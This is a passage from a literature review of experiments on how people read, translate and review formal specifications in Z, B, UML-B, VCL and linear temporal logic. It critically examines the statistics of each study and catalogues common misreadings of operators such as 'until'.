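*Reasoning about formal software specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1996) reports a pilot study in which people read, wrote, translated and reasoned about specifications. Participants often made the same mistakes, and on one task every participant made the same error in translating a simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues point out that teams may overlook such errors in a group review. A second reviewer adds little protection if they are likely to misread a line in the same way as the first.

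Their 1998 paper reports accuracy but no confidence ratings, so it can't show whether the people who reversed a rule doubted their answers.

### Predicting where readers will go wrong

Vinter and colleagues used the results to build a model of what they called inferential complexity. For implications, its inputs are the kind of material, the inference needed and the reader's self-rated expertise. Its output is the probability that the reader draws the right conclusion. In simplified form, with the constants combined,

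log-odds(right conclusion) = 2.38 + material + inference + expertise

The terms take these values:

- material: −0.88 if abstract, 0 if realistic
- inference: +2.92 for modus ponens, +0.86 for denying the antecedent, +0.70 for modus tollens, 0 for affirming the consequent
- expertise: −1.78 for a novice, −0.02 for a proficient user, 0 for an expert

Log-odds of z correspond to a probability of eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ). Negation is not an input because it did not significantly improve the predictions. The formula gives the following chances of a right answer for novices and experts.

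| Inference | Novice, abstract | Novice, realistic | Expert, abstract | Expert, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 93% | 97% | 99% | over 99% |
| Modus tollens | 60% | 79% | 90% | 96% |
| Denying the antecedent | 64% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| Affirming the consequent | 43% | 65% | 82% | 92% |

The paper demonstrates the model on a missile system. The system's specification requires that if the missile's current position is not the target, the report is Miss. Given that the report is Hit, a reader should conclude by modus tollens that the missile is at the target. The model predicts a 95.6% chance that an expert will make this inference, and about a 60% chance for a novice who sees the same logic with single letters for names.

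Vinter and colleagues then rewrite the rule so that if the report is Hit, the position is the target. The two rules are equivalent, because a report must be either Hit or Miss, but the reader now needs only modus ponens. The predicted chance of failure falls to 0.5% for the expert and 2.9% for the novice. Part of the novice's improvement comes from the realistic names in the rewritten version. With realistic names in both versions, the novice's predicted chance of failure falls from 21% to 2.9%.

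That is still a big predicted gain from a small change, but the gain depends on which question the reader asks. With the rewritten rule, a reader who knows that the missile is not at the target and wants to know what the report will be must use modus tollens, whereas the original wording made that question easy. An author can choose the wording that suits the most important question, but a reviewer may need to ask both questions.

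The test of the model was weak because Vinter and colleagues checked it only against the answers they had used to build it. It correctly classified 562 of the 640 answers (87.81%) as right or wrong, but about 85% of the answers were right, so predicting a right answer every time would have done nearly as well. If the researchers used the customary cut-off of 50%, the model predicts a wrong answer only when a novice has an abstract task that invites affirming the consequent. By another measure, the model accounts for 18% of the variation in the answers.

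The ranking of the inferences is more trustworthy than the exact probabilities, partly because psychologists had also found modus ponens easier than modus tollens in ordinary language. The probabilities would need testing on new readers and on new, more complicated specifications, since the model covers single rules and the researchers had not yet studied rules nested inside other rules. Vinter (1998), in his thesis *Evaluating formal specifications*, calls the model "tentative".

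### A class that did well

A later study seemed to contradict these results. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students from an optional university course after about two months of training in Z. The students answered 14 multiple-choice questions without time pressure. Each question gave a small specification and some input data, and asked which results were possible.

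Siu and colleagues quote three scores from the paper correctly, but they describe the 89% as a score for recognizing symbols, which understates what the questions required. Those questions concerned functions and relational override, which updates a function by replacing some of its values, and students had to work out what these did to the data.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer got results similar to those of Vinter and colleagues but interpreted them differently. Their students were right on 83% of questions about a single implication, and Vinter's participants on about 85% of theirs. Vinter and colleagues saw large numbers of errors, while Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer concluded that most students understood implications and that Vinter's findings "do not necessarily hold". The fairer interpretation depends on the use, since 83% is good for a class after two months but would be worrying for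 the only reviewer of a reactor's control program.

The students' tasks were also different, and probably easier. Working out a result from given inputs means reasoning forwards through the rule. Modus tollens and affirming the consequent require reasoning backwards from a result, and Vinter's participants found these two inferences the hardest. The students' score is therefore little evidence of how they would have done on a task like SetColour. Siu and colleagues add that the students were an even narrower group than Vinter's participants, since all were taking a course in the subject at the time.

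In their 1998 paper, Vinter and colleagues measured the conclusions that people drew from single rules and did not count defects in specifications. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer mistakenly cite the paper as showing that the number of defects in a specification rises with the number of implications in it.

The class study is more useful as a supplement to the earlier work, because it tested the nested rules that Vinter and colleagues had left for later. Accuracy fell to 66% when one implication contained another. Rewriting a single implication without the arrow, as "not A, or B", made no difference to accuracy, which was 82.5%. In a second questionnaire, the students rated different ways of writing the same specification, but the ratings recorded which they preferred, not which they understood better.

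The 63% for incomplete operations is the most relevant result for judging specifications. An incomplete operation leaves part of the outcome open, as SetColour would if it lacked its last line. A question that used an operation called Add, whose precondition did not cover every situation, caused particular trouble. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read the specification like a program and assumed that anything it didn't mention would stay the same. If so, they mentally added a condition that was not there, and a reviewer who does that will not notice that a specification is too weak. The researchers advise specification writers to state what an operation does in every case. That would help readers of a finished specification, but not a reviewer who has to notice that a case is missing.

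### Years of experience and coursework

Siu and colleagues summarize Vinter's work as showing that years of experience predicted accuracy best, better than the type of training, and that short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. The 1998 results for implications support only part of this. Accuracy rose with years of Z use (correlation 0.41), but it correlated slightly more strongly with self-rated expertise (0.45), which was also the first variable to enter the model. With 40 people, the difference between these correlations is too small to be meaningful.

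The model's values for expertise suggest that most of the benefit of experience comes early. Novices did much worse than proficient users, who did about as well as experts. This is hard to interpret because participants rated their own expertise, and people who find Z easy may call themselves proficient sooner. The pattern may also reflect self-selection, since people who find Z hard may stop using it.

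The effect of coursework is even harder to isolate. Of the 120 participants, 110 had studied formal logic, which left too few without it for a useful comparison. The class study had no untrained group or earlier test for comparison. All of its students had taken the same course, and none had studied specification before. Their scores show what a class can do after two months of Z, but some students might have answered the questions about implications just as well before the course.

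## Effects of notation, structure and length

Whoever writes a specification chooses its notation and structure and largely decides its length. If any of these choices made mistakes easier to see, a team could improve its reviews without retraining anyone. Experiments on these choices have mostly used computing students and have usually measured understanding rather than judgements of correctness.

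### Z against Java

In *Exploring the Barriers to Formal Specification* (Snook, 2001), engineers at companies that used formal methods said that formal specifications are no harder to understand than code. Snook and Rachel Harrison tested this by comparing a Z specification with a Java program that implemented it. Both described vehicles that move along roads one space at a time and, at the end of a road, move to the first space of a randomly chosen next road if that space is free. Snook wrote the Z first, gave the Java the same structure, and left comments out of both.

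The 36 participants were second-year students who had taken courses in both Z and Java. Half, chosen at random, read the Z version and the other half read the Java version. They had to describe in English what objects the text represented, how these objects behaved, and what one named part was for. A marker who did not know which version each student had read gave one mark for each of 22 points the answer mentioned. The Java group averaged about 8.9 marks and the Z group about 8.3, but the Z group scored more marks per minute, about 0.49 compared with 0.46.

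Failing to find a difference between Z and Java does not show that they are equally easy to understand, so Snook calculated how much worse Z might be. With 95% confidence, the average score for Z in the wider population is at least 75% of the score for Java. This is more informative than a null result alone, but a quarter is a large margin, and the data do not fully support Snook's conclusion that formal specifications are no more difficult to understand than code. Both groups mentioned only about 40% of the points, which may mean that both texts were hard, although some students probably understood more than they wrote down.

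Snook had tested the Java program but only read through the Z specification, and later found three accidental mistakes in the specification. Two were trivial. In the third, two schemas used another schema, `pickRoad`, as if it were a function that returns a road. Z does not allow this, and there is no obvious correction. None of the 18 student readers commented on any of the mistakes. Snook assumes that they guessed the intended meaning. Guessing helps a reader understand what the author meant, but a reviewer who mentally corrects mistakes without reporting them will approve a faulty specification. Nobody had asked the students to look for mistakes, so the result does not show how often reviewers would detect them.

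The Z text has another fault, which is not on Snook's list. It describes a road only by its length, and in Z two such records are the same if all their components are equal, so a road network can't contain two different roads of the same length. The Java program allows such roads because its objects are distinct even when their contents match. The specification is therefore too strong, and a type checker would not detect the error.

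### Legal English against Java

Carew and colleagues cited Snook and Harrison's result as their main reason for using a Java program in place of a formal specification in their pilot study of Irish election rules. That result is weak support for the substitution, because it came from one small example and did not rule out a 25% difference. Carew and colleagues' study is better read as a comparison of legal English with code.

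In a study by Carew and colleagues, four postgraduates read the rules in their legal wording and four read them as Java code. All eight answered ten multiple-choice questions with the text in front of them. The median score was 6.5 for the legal text and 3.5 for the Java. The paper gives a p-value of 0.58 for this difference, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.06, so the printed value is probably missing a zero. The legal group took a median of 4 minutes per correct answer and the Java group 9.1, a significant difference (p = 0.021).

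These figures are tentative because the study had only eight participants. The Java was also longer and spread over six files, so its readers had to switch between documents. That could explain the slower answers even if the notation made no difference.

### Diagrams against text

B is a textual formal notation related to Z. UML is a standard family of software diagrams that many programmers already know. UML-B combines the two by drawing objects and their states as UML diagrams and writing the remaining conditions in B. *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*, by Razali, Snook and colleagues, compared UML-B with plain B in a crossover experiment with 41 third-year and master's students. Each student spent 35 minutes on a UML-B model of one system and 35 minutes on a B model of another, and the order varied between students. The UML-B models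 had three diagrams each, and the B models filled five pages.

Students answered five open questions on each model, about its symbols, its inputs and outputs, its relation to the real system and how to modify it. They scored 0.75 marks per minute with UML-B and 0.66 with B. Adjusted for session order, the advantage of UML-B had a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16 marks per minute (one-sided p = 0.012). On the modification question alone, they scored 0.98 marks per minute with UML-B and 0.68 with B, and the interval for the difference was 0.03 to 0.50 (p = 0.011).

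Razali and colleagues conclude that UML-B could be up to 16% easier to understand than B, and up to 50% easier for modification. These percentages are mistaken, because 0.16 and 0.50 are differences in marks per minute. As a share of the B score, UML-B's estimated advantage is about 13% overall and 39% for modification, and both estimates are very uncertain.

UML-B still leaves many conditions as text, but the Visual Contract Language (VCL) draws these too. For example, it shows that one set is part of another by placing one rounded shape inside the other. In *An Experimental Scrutiny of Visual Design Modelling*, Amálio, Briand and Kelsen compared VCL with the usual combination of UML diagrams and OCL, a textual language for the conditions that UML can't draw. Their 43 participants were students at four universities in Portugal, Luxembourg and the UK. They used both notations on both a library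 system and a flight booking system.

One task in this experiment was to find planted defects. Each model contained 36 or 39, and participants had 25 minutes. They found 27% of the defects with VCL and 19% with UML and OCL, a difference of 8 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 10). They also correctly answered 67% of multiple-choice questions about a finished model with VCL and 61% with UML and OCL. Both differences remained significant after a correction for the 31 hypotheses tested.

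The advantage for VCL is probably real in this setting, but the notation may not be the only cause. Two of the three experimenters had designed VCL, and each notation came with its own software. The defects also differed. In the library system, for instance, the VCL model omitted authors' names, while the UML model omitted the whole class of authors. Amálio and colleagues matched the number of defects in each part of the models but could not ensure that the defects were equally hard to find. Their measure also leaves out false alarms, so VCL may only have made people more willing to report a problem.

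Even with the better notation, people missed about three-quarters of the defects, partly because they had only 25 minutes, which is less than a minute per defect. But the task is also hard for specialists. One of the VCL diagrams in the paper requires every customer with a savings account to have a current account too. Amálio and colleagues reverse this in the accompanying English sentence, where they describe the current-account customers as a subset of the savings-account customers.

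### Patterns against formulas

A third alternative to formulas is a fixed vocabulary of patterns. For temporal properties, an author can write that "logged" responds to "received" instead of `G (received → F logged)`. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) compared such patterns with LTL and with a query language for streams of events. In two experiments with 216 participants in total, each person worked with only one notation. Participants understood the patterns best, followed by the event language and then LTL.

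A pattern's name spares readers the operators they find difficult, but it also hides details. For example, "responds to" doesn't show whether an entry logged at the moment of receipt counts as a response. In the LTL formula it does, because F includes the present, but a reader who needs to know this has to look up the pattern's definition and read the formula. Patterns also help only with requirements that fit one of them.

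### Speed, preference and accuracy

Marks per minute can rise because people make fewer mistakes or because they work faster. Someone who earns 6 marks in 6 minutes has a higher rate than someone who earns 9 in 12, but the second person understood more. Razali and colleagues recorded scores and times separately but report only the rate. They state that UML-B speeds up comprehension "with accuracy", but the published figures don't show whether its readers gave more correct answers. If they were only faster, UML-B would save reviewers time but wouldn't prevent wrong approvals.

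Scoring readers by correct answers per minute can even favor those who give up. Carew and colleagues asked one reader of each version to think aloud. The reader of the legal text complained about "lawyer English" and finished in ten minutes, while the reader of the Java checked the answers again and took 37 minutes. Both got four answers right, so the first reader's rate was nearly four times as high.

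The experiment by Amálio and colleagues has a milder form of this problem. Everybody had the same 25 minutes, so people who read VCL faster would have found more defects even if they were no better at recognizing them. Letting participants continue until they think they have found everything would separate reading speed from the ability to recognize defects, but the experiment would take longer.

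Preference is a worse guide than speed to how well people understand a notation. Of the 34 students who gave Razali and colleagues their opinion, 15 preferred B, 10 preferred UML-B and 9 liked both. Twenty-three rated B easy or very easy to understand, compared with 15 for UML-B, although the group scored faster with UML-B. Familiarity is a likely reason why students favoured B, since the course had spent nine hours on B and one on UML-B. Of the eight students who missed the UML-B hour, seven still scored faster with UML-B, and four of those seven preferred B.

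Participants' opinions of VCL matched their performance on some tasks but not on others. For invariants, 65% preferred VCL and 19% preferred OCL, but their accuracy in writing invariants was 20% with either notation. In Snook's experiment, seven of the Z readers remarked that Z or formal specification was difficult, while only three Java readers said this of code. However, the two groups had similar scores, and both rated their text as harder than an English version by almost the same amount.

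The same difference between scores and ratings occurs with ordinary programs. Finney, Fedorec and Fenton (1997), in *The effects of structure on the comprehensibility of formal specifications*, describe an experiment by Takang, Grubb and Macredie in which 89 students read programs with and without comments and full variable names. Comments improved the students' scores but not their ratings of how understandable the program was, while full names improved only the ratings.

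Notation can also affect which design people prefer. In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of OCL on Early Learners*, Khazaei asked 36 students to choose between two designs for browsing a library of horror films. One stored a rating for each film, and the other kept a chart of the films in order of rating. When the students saw the designs as simple tables, 22 preferred the one with ratings, but only 15 did after seeing both in OCL. Finding the next more horrific film in OCL requires a nested condition in the ratings design, but only a move to the next position in the chart design.

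An earlier experiment with Z produced a much bigger shift, from 61% in favour of the ratings to 20%. The evidence for the shift in OCL is weaker than Khazaei suggests, because the significance test assumes two separate groups, but the same students answered both times. Nobody measured whether the students understood either version. But if the effect is real, reviewers may approve of a specification partly because it is short and easy to read, which has little to do with whether it is correct.

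### Dividing a specification into parts

Z authors can divide a specification into schemas, just as programmers divide long programs into small functions. Finney and colleagues tested whether this helps readers. They wrote three versions of a specification for a company's telephone directory, with operations such as adding a person and moving a phone. They varied the number of schemas, kept the comments and notation the same, and intended all three versions to have the same meaning.

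The 65 participants were computing students at the end of a course with about 40 hours of Z. The experimenters divided them into three groups, using the previous year's marks to make the groups similar in ability, and gave each group one version to read. Students had an hour to answer 20 questions, which asked them to find the line that states a given fact, explain a symbol, describe the purpose of a line or add a feature.

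| Version | Main schemas | Lines | Readers | Average score out of 60 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 121 | 23 | 20.5 | 7 and 41 |
| B | 6 | 159 | 23 | 26.7 | 9 and 47 |
| C | 18 | 165 | 19 | 27.5 | 10 and 45 |

The three averages differed significantly (p = 0.026). In simple pairwise tests, both divided versions scored significantly higher than the single schema, A (p = 0.023 for B and 0.020 for C), while B and C did not differ significantly (p = 0.76). Because making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, Finney and colleagues also applied Tukey's test, which corrects for this. It requires a difference of 6.63 marks, so C's lead over A (6.95) is significant but B's (6.13) is not. In their main text they nevertheless claim that the stricter tests confirmed both differences, while in their appendix they call the one between B and A very close.

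There is reasonable evidence that one 110-line schema is harder to understand than many small ones, and slightly weaker evidence that it is harder than schemas of about 20 lines. There is no evidence that 20 lines is the best size, although Snook cites a later version of the study as support for that claim. The 95% interval for the difference between B and C runs from about 7 marks in favour of C to 5 in favour of B, and an experiment that compares only three sizes can't locate the best one.

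The scores also don't show why division helped. Several questions required a line number, and a reader can find a line faster in a short, named schema. Division also simplified the logic. Version A joined all the operations with "or" in one large condition that had further alternatives nested inside, while version C removed a level of nesting by giving each operation its own schema. Separate scores for each kind of question might have distinguished these explanations, but Finney and colleagues left that analysis for later. They also did not record times, but suspected that readers of many small schemas might lose time turning pages.

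Dividing a specification into parts may also have a drawback. According to Finney and colleagues, Mitchell, Loomes and Howse reorganized a published Z specification and concluded that the whole had become easier to understand but the individual parts harder. Reviewers need to understand both, because some faults are visible in a single schema and others only in how the schemas fit together.

The printed excerpts of the directory contain a fault. In version C, the operation that deletes a person includes the line `location′ = location`, which keeps every phone in its office, but the corresponding part of version B lacks this line. Because a Z variable may change unless a condition prevents it, deleting a person in version B could move other people's phones to different offices. Version B is therefore too weak, and the versions are not identical in function, although the experimenters believed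 they were. One question printed for version A was which line guarantees that a phone stays in place when a person is removed. If readers of version B got the same question, they had no such line to find. They can have lost only a few marks because of this, but Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's students overlooked the same kind of omission.

### Length and complexity

The directory experiment also shows why length is hard to study. Version A was the shortest and its readers scored lowest, but the more readable versions were longer because they needed extra lines to separate the schemas. A longer text can leave less for the reader to work out. An engineer at the software company Praxis told Snook, for example, that it can be better to write out what an operation changes than to let the change follow from an invariant, even though the extra line is strictly redundant.

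Experimenters have therefore tried measures other than the number of lines, such as the number of symbols in a formula and its nesting depth, which is the number of operators that enclose its most deeply nested part. A common measure for code is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program and rises by one with each simple decision. Khazaei mentions work by Reynoso and colleagues that relates people's understanding of OCL to object coupling, which is roughly how many other objects an expression refers to.

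These measures are easy to calculate, but they miss much of what makes a specification difficult. The two formulas for message logging, for instance, guarantee different behavior but differ by only one symbol and one level of nesting. Apart from negations, Vinter and colleagues' rules for the missile report were the same length before and after rewriting, yet their model predicted very different error rates for the two versions. Nesting has the best support of these measures, since Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's students did much worse on nested implications.

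The usual reason to doubt an experiment that finds no effect of length is that its specifications were all short. Suppose that each extra symbol lowers the chance of a right answer by half a percentage point, starting from 70% at 10 symbols. The chance is then 65% at 20 symbols and 50% at 50 symbols. By the formula used above for reading aids, an experiment comparing 10 symbols with 20 would need about 1,370 independent judgements of each length to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An experiment comparing 10 symbols with 50 would need only about 90 of each. With a few hundred judgements, an experiment would probably miss the effect if its longest specifications had 20 symbols, but detect it if they had 50.

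Difficulty may not increase steadily with length. A reader can keep a one-line formula in mind and check it as a whole, but has to go back and forth in a specification of several pages. If the difficulty begins only with specifications of that length, experiments on one-line formulas will not find it, however many people take part. Studies of robot specifications, invariants and generated assertions need short texts so that participants can judge several in one sitting, which limits what the studies can show about length.

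Experimenters also rarely assign length at random. If they collect specifications and then count the symbols, the long ones differ from the short ones in other ways. The long ones may describe more familiar behaviour or spell out steps that a terse formula leaves implicit. These differences can hide a harmful effect of length or make one appear where none exists. In a study of only 20 or 30 specifications, one unusually hard short formula can change the result.

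Even if the number of conditions doesn't affect how accurately people judge each one, they can still be more likely to make a mistake somewhere in a longer specification. Suppose a reader judges each condition correctly 95% of the time, however many there are, and the judgements are independent. The chance of judging all of them correctly is then 77% for 5 conditions and 36% for 20.

None of the experiments on structure and notation directly tested the effect of length. Snook calls his example tiny compared with a real problem, and Finney and colleagues say that theirs, at up to 165 lines, could not represent an industrial system. To test length directly, experimenters could build long specifications out of short ones, plant the same fault in versions with 5, 20 and 80 conditions, and assign readers to a length at random. They could then record how often readers find the fault, how often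 they report faults that don't exist and how long they take.

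## What readers get wrong in temporal logic formulas

People also misread one-line formulas. Much of the evidence comes from linear temporal logic (LTL), whose operators have short definitions and familiar English names that can suggest slightly different meanings.

An example panel has a red light and a blue light. In one infinite trace, only red is on in states 0 and 1, both are on in state 2, and only blue is on from state 3 onwards.

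| Formula | Operator | True if | On this trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Red` | none | red is on in state 0 | true |
| `X Blue` | next | blue is on in state 1 | false |
| `F Blue` | eventually | blue is on in at least one state, which may be state 0 | true |
| `G Red` | always | red is on in every state | false |
| `Red U Blue` | until | blue is on in some state k, and red is on in every state before k | true, with k = 2 |

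When operators are nested, the inner formula applies from a later starting point. `F G Blue` is true here because blue is on in every state from state 2 onwards. Readers have trouble with the rules that a formula without an operator concerns only state 0 and that "until" doesn't restrict the red light once blue has come on.

### A study of students and researchers

Greenman and colleagues began their study after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience, many of whom knew some LTL, spotted it.

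The first round took place in 2020, when 90 students on a logic course translated formulas and wrote questions for each other. The software prioritised questions that produced disagreement, so the list of likely errors did not depend only on what experts expected to be hard. The researchers drew 15 possible misconceptions from the answers and tested them in three more rounds, with 57 students on the next year's course, 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, and 11 students who thought aloud as they worked. The last group answered questions about a locomotive's engine, door and headlight instead of coloured lights, and made similar errors.

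A wrong answer can come from a slip or from a misconception, which is a wrong idea about what an operator means. The researchers sorted wrong answers into categories, most of which describe a particular misconception, and used the spoken explanations to check that participants really held these misconceptions.

| Group | Trace matching | LTL into English | English into LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, round 2 | 12% wrong | 23% wrong | 47% wrong |
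| Researchers, round 3 | 3% wrong | 15% wrong | 28% wrong |
| Students, round 4 | 14% wrong | 24% wrong | 47% wrong |

The trace-matching percentages include only the errors that Greenman and colleagues tied to a misconception, as a share of all answers, so the full error rates may be higher. Someone guessing would be right half the time.

### The main misreadings

Each row below shows a correct reading, a mistaken reading, and a trace that satisfies only one of them. R and B stand for the red and blue lights, a dash means both are off, and the last state repeats forever.

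| Formula | Correct reading | Mistaken reading | Trace | Does it satisfy the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Red U Blue` | blue must come on at some point | blue may never come on if red stays on | R | no |
| `Red U Blue` | red may stay on after blue comes on | red must go off when blue comes on | R, RB | yes |
| `Red → X X X Red` | if red is on now, it is on three states later | whenever red is on, it is on three states later | –, R, – | yes |
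| `Red` | red is on now | red is on at some point | –, R | no |
| `F (Red and X G not Red)` | red is on at some point and never again after it | red is on in exactly one state | R, –, R, – | yes |
| `G (Red → Blue)` | blue is on whenever red is | blue is on in the state after red | R, B, – | no |
| `X X X Red` | red is on three states from now | red is on for three states | –, –, –, R, – | yes |

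The first misreading of "until" was the most common. About half of the students in round 2 made this mistake, as did nine of the 11 in round 4 and two researchers. English allows this reading, since someone who promises to wait until the rain stops does not promise that the rain will stop. Logicians use a separate operator, weak until, for this meaning. A reviewer who confuses the two operators may approve `Red U Blue` for a system in which blue need never come on, although the formula is too strong because it requires blue to come on eventually.

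The second misreading makes a formula seem to guarantee more than it does. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides, illustrates it with the sentence "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". Most people would expect the motor to stop on arrival. But a robot that arrives and runs its motor forever satisfies `On U Arrived`, and ruling this out requires `On U (not On and Arrived)`. Greenman and colleagues' survey included a formula that can reveal both misreadings, `(Red U Blue) and G Red`, which means that red is always on and blue is on at some point. Someone who thinks blue is optional will translate it as "red is always on", and someone who thinks red must go off will find it contradictory.

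Readers also add operators that are not in the formula. Eight of the 57 students in round 2 and four of the 11 in round 4 read `Red → X X X Red` as if it began with G. So did four of the about 17 researchers who would have seen this formula, given that each researcher received three of the five reading questions at random. Experience may not do much to prevent this error, though the numbers are small.

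When people wrote formulas, they tended to make the opposite mistake and leave G out. This was the most common writing error, and people made it on every writing question in every round. If an author omits G and a reviewer mentally adds it during review, the reviewer will read the faulty formula as the author intended and approve it.

Some participants instead read the formula as if it contained an F, and said that a trace satisfied `Red` even though red came on only later. Greenman and colleagues considered whether they had misunderstood where the trace starts, but found no sign of this when people thought aloud.

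The formula `F (Red and X G not Red)` is a common wrong translation of "red is on in exactly one state". It allows red to flash many times before the last flash, because F can match any red state. People who write it seem to assume that F matches only the first one. A correct version is `(not Red) U (Red and X G not Red)`, which keeps red off until its only appearance. Twelve students in round 2, three in round 4 and two formal methods researchers made this error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. A few participants made a similar mistake with `F G Red`, which they thought prevented red from flickering before it stayed on. Anyone who reads the message-logging formula `G (received → F G logged)` this way will wrongly believe that an entry can't disappear once the system has logged it.

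Some students also assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula mentions a change. That assumption is wrong in both LTL and Z. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer suspected that their students made it with Z.

A related error is to overlook that an implication holds whenever its condition is false. Several participants took `G (Red → (X not Red and X X Red))` to mean that red blinks forever. The formula requires blinking only once red has come on, so a panel whose red light never comes on also satisfies it. Greenman and colleagues compare this error to confirmation bias, since the readers seem to have considered only the obvious example. They suggest that people might avoid the error if they also had to give one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

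Timing errors were common in both directions of translation. Some people applied the right-hand side of an implication to the next state, as in the sixth row of the table, perhaps because "if red, then blue" sounds like a sequence. Others misjudged which state a chain of X operators refers to.

Replacing the letters with English words doesn't solve these problems and can create new ones. The students in round 2 used a language called Electrum, which writes X as `after`. Some of them wrote `Red after (not Red)` to mean that red is on and then goes off. In Electrum, `after` applies only to the formula that follows it, and Electrum silently inserted "and" at the space before `after`. The result was valid Electrum, but in longer formulas it could mean something quite different from what the student intended. The developers of Alloy, the modelling language that Electrum extends, agreed to stop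 inserting "and" at spaces within a line. The course renamed `after` to `next_state`, which appeared to help.

### Why reading went better than writing

Every group made fewer errors translating LTL into English than English into LTL. Someone writing a formula has to supply every operator, including those the English sentence leaves unstated, while someone reading a formula can see them. English answers are also easier to get right by accident, because someone who misunderstands "until" can still translate it word for word.

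Ambiguous English explains only a small part of the gap. If the 18 reasonable variants in round 2 had counted as correct, the error rate for writing would still have been about 41%. The reading and writing questions described different behaviours, so some of the gap may come from harder writing questions.

The reading figures are more relevant to someone who only reviews formulas, but they may be too optimistic, because lenient marking hides some misunderstandings and the formulas were very short. Even at the researchers' error rate of 15%, if errors are independent, a person who reads ten formulas has about an 80% chance of misreading at least one. But a reviewer usually knows the system and what the formula is supposed to mean. That knowledge can help the reviewer spot a mistake, but it can also lead them to read a formula as if a missing G were there.

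Reviewers who read a formula as if it had an extra G, or who assume that red goes off when blue comes on, think the formula is stronger than it is, so they may accept one that is too weak. Reviewers who read in an extra F or treat "until" as weak think the formula is weaker than it is, so they may reject a correct formula or fail to notice that one is too strong.

Language models can now write the formula, but people still have to read it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that people without training in formal methods can't easily tell whether a valid formula matches the requirement. One remedy it proposes is an explanation that connects each part of the requirement to a part of the formula. Such an explanation would need to avoid using "until" without clarifying it, because the word alone would correct neither misreading of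 that operator. Prasad and colleagues' slides describe another approach, in which people judge example traces and never see the formulas.

### What a later study replicated

The research group repeated the work with new participants between 2022 and 2024. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed two classes at a British university, researchers at a symposium on temporal logic, and an embedded-systems class at an American university. The first three groups answered questions about a version of LTL in which traces end, and translated most items into or out of both that version and ordinary LTL. The American students worked only with ordinary LTL.

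| Group | Respondents | Trace matching | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British students, 2023 | 22 | 2% wrong | 16% wrong | 21% wrong |
| British students, 2024 | 18 | 3% wrong | 16% wrong | 25% wrong |
| Symposium researchers | 24 | 8% wrong | 20% wrong | 34% wrong |
| American students, before the lecture | 31 | 27% wrong | 48% wrong | 66% wrong |
| American students, after the lecture | 24 | 20% wrong | 39% wrong | 63% wrong |

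The groups answered different sets of questions, so comparisons between rows are unreliable. But the order of difficulty was the same in every row and matched the first study. All the main misconceptions in the original catalogue appeared again.

The mistake with "exactly one state" was again common among experts. Four symposium researchers made it, probably out of about ten who saw the question, since each received only two of the five writing questions. They may have rushed, because the organizers had set aside 15 minutes for the survey.

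The last misreading in the table of traces, that X covers a run of states, was new to the catalogue. In the first study, 95% of the round 2 students had correctly answered a question about whether X constrains both the current state and the next. But some of the American beginners wrote `G (not X X X Red)` for "red cannot stay on for three states in a row". That formula forbids red in every state from state 3 onwards.

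Readers also make mistakes with finite traces, because X requires a next state to exist. On an infinite trace, the formula `G (Red → X (not Red and X Red))` makes red blink once it has come on. On a finite trace it bans red, because every red state requires another one two states later and the trace ends. Seven people, including one of the symposium researchers, described the formula as a blinking rule and did not notice the ban. A reviewer who knows the operators but forgets which kind of trace the tool uses could make the same mistake.

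### Whether instruction reduces the errors

The American class came closest to a before-and-after comparison. The students first read the textbook and took an introductory survey, then attended a lecture on LTL and took a slightly revised version of the full survey from the first study. Error rates fell by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the task. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues call this encouraging because the second survey was harder. But fewer students took it, and those who did had already practised on the first.

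One question, about red staying on for three states in a row, appeared in both surveys. Before the lecture, eight of 31 students (26%) treated X as covering a run of states, and three of 24 (13%) did so after it. With so few students, the drop could easily be chance.

A comparison of the two universities suggests that the students' background matters at least as much as a lecture. After one lecture on LTL, the British class of 2023 also took the survey from the first study, and 92% of its answers were correct. The American students got about 64% right after their lecture. The British students were taking an advanced elective on temporal logic, while LTL was a brief topic in the American course, so the classes probably differed in interest and preparation.

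The researchers have since turned their catalogue into a free online tutor, described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025). The tutor creates the wrong options for its multiple-choice questions by applying rules to a correct formula, each of which builds in one misconception. One example requires that whenever the engine is on, the headlight is on then or later, which is written `G (engine → F headlight)`. Deleting G gives one wrong option and deleting F gives another. A learner who picks the first has probably overlooked the need for "always", and the tutor shows a trace that satisfies either the chosen formula or the correct one, but not both. After five wrong answers, it also explains the learner's most likely misconception, and it chooses later questions to test that misconception.

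By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 of the tutor's questions, 23% of them incorrectly. The most common error, at 29% of the wrong answers, was again to expect a G that was not there. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the surveys, because the tutor gives people questions on their weak points.

The tutor doesn't ask people to translate formulas into English. Prasad and colleagues left this exercise out because software can't reliably mark the answers and because people had done well at it in the first study. Choosing the formula that matches a sentence is still good practice for reviewers, and arguably closer to their task than writing a translation. However, a reviewer usually sees only one formula, without a correct alternative beside it to draw attention to a missing operator.

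The 2025 paper does not test whether people who use the tutor improve. The 2026 slides address this with a statistical model that relates the chance of a right answer to the number of questions a person has answered, allowing for differences between students and between formulas. Such a model can show whether people get better at the tutor's questions. To test whether they become better reviewers, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the tutor or to ordinary teaching, and later have both groups judge unfamiliar formulas.

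## Validating robot behaviour against signal temporal logic

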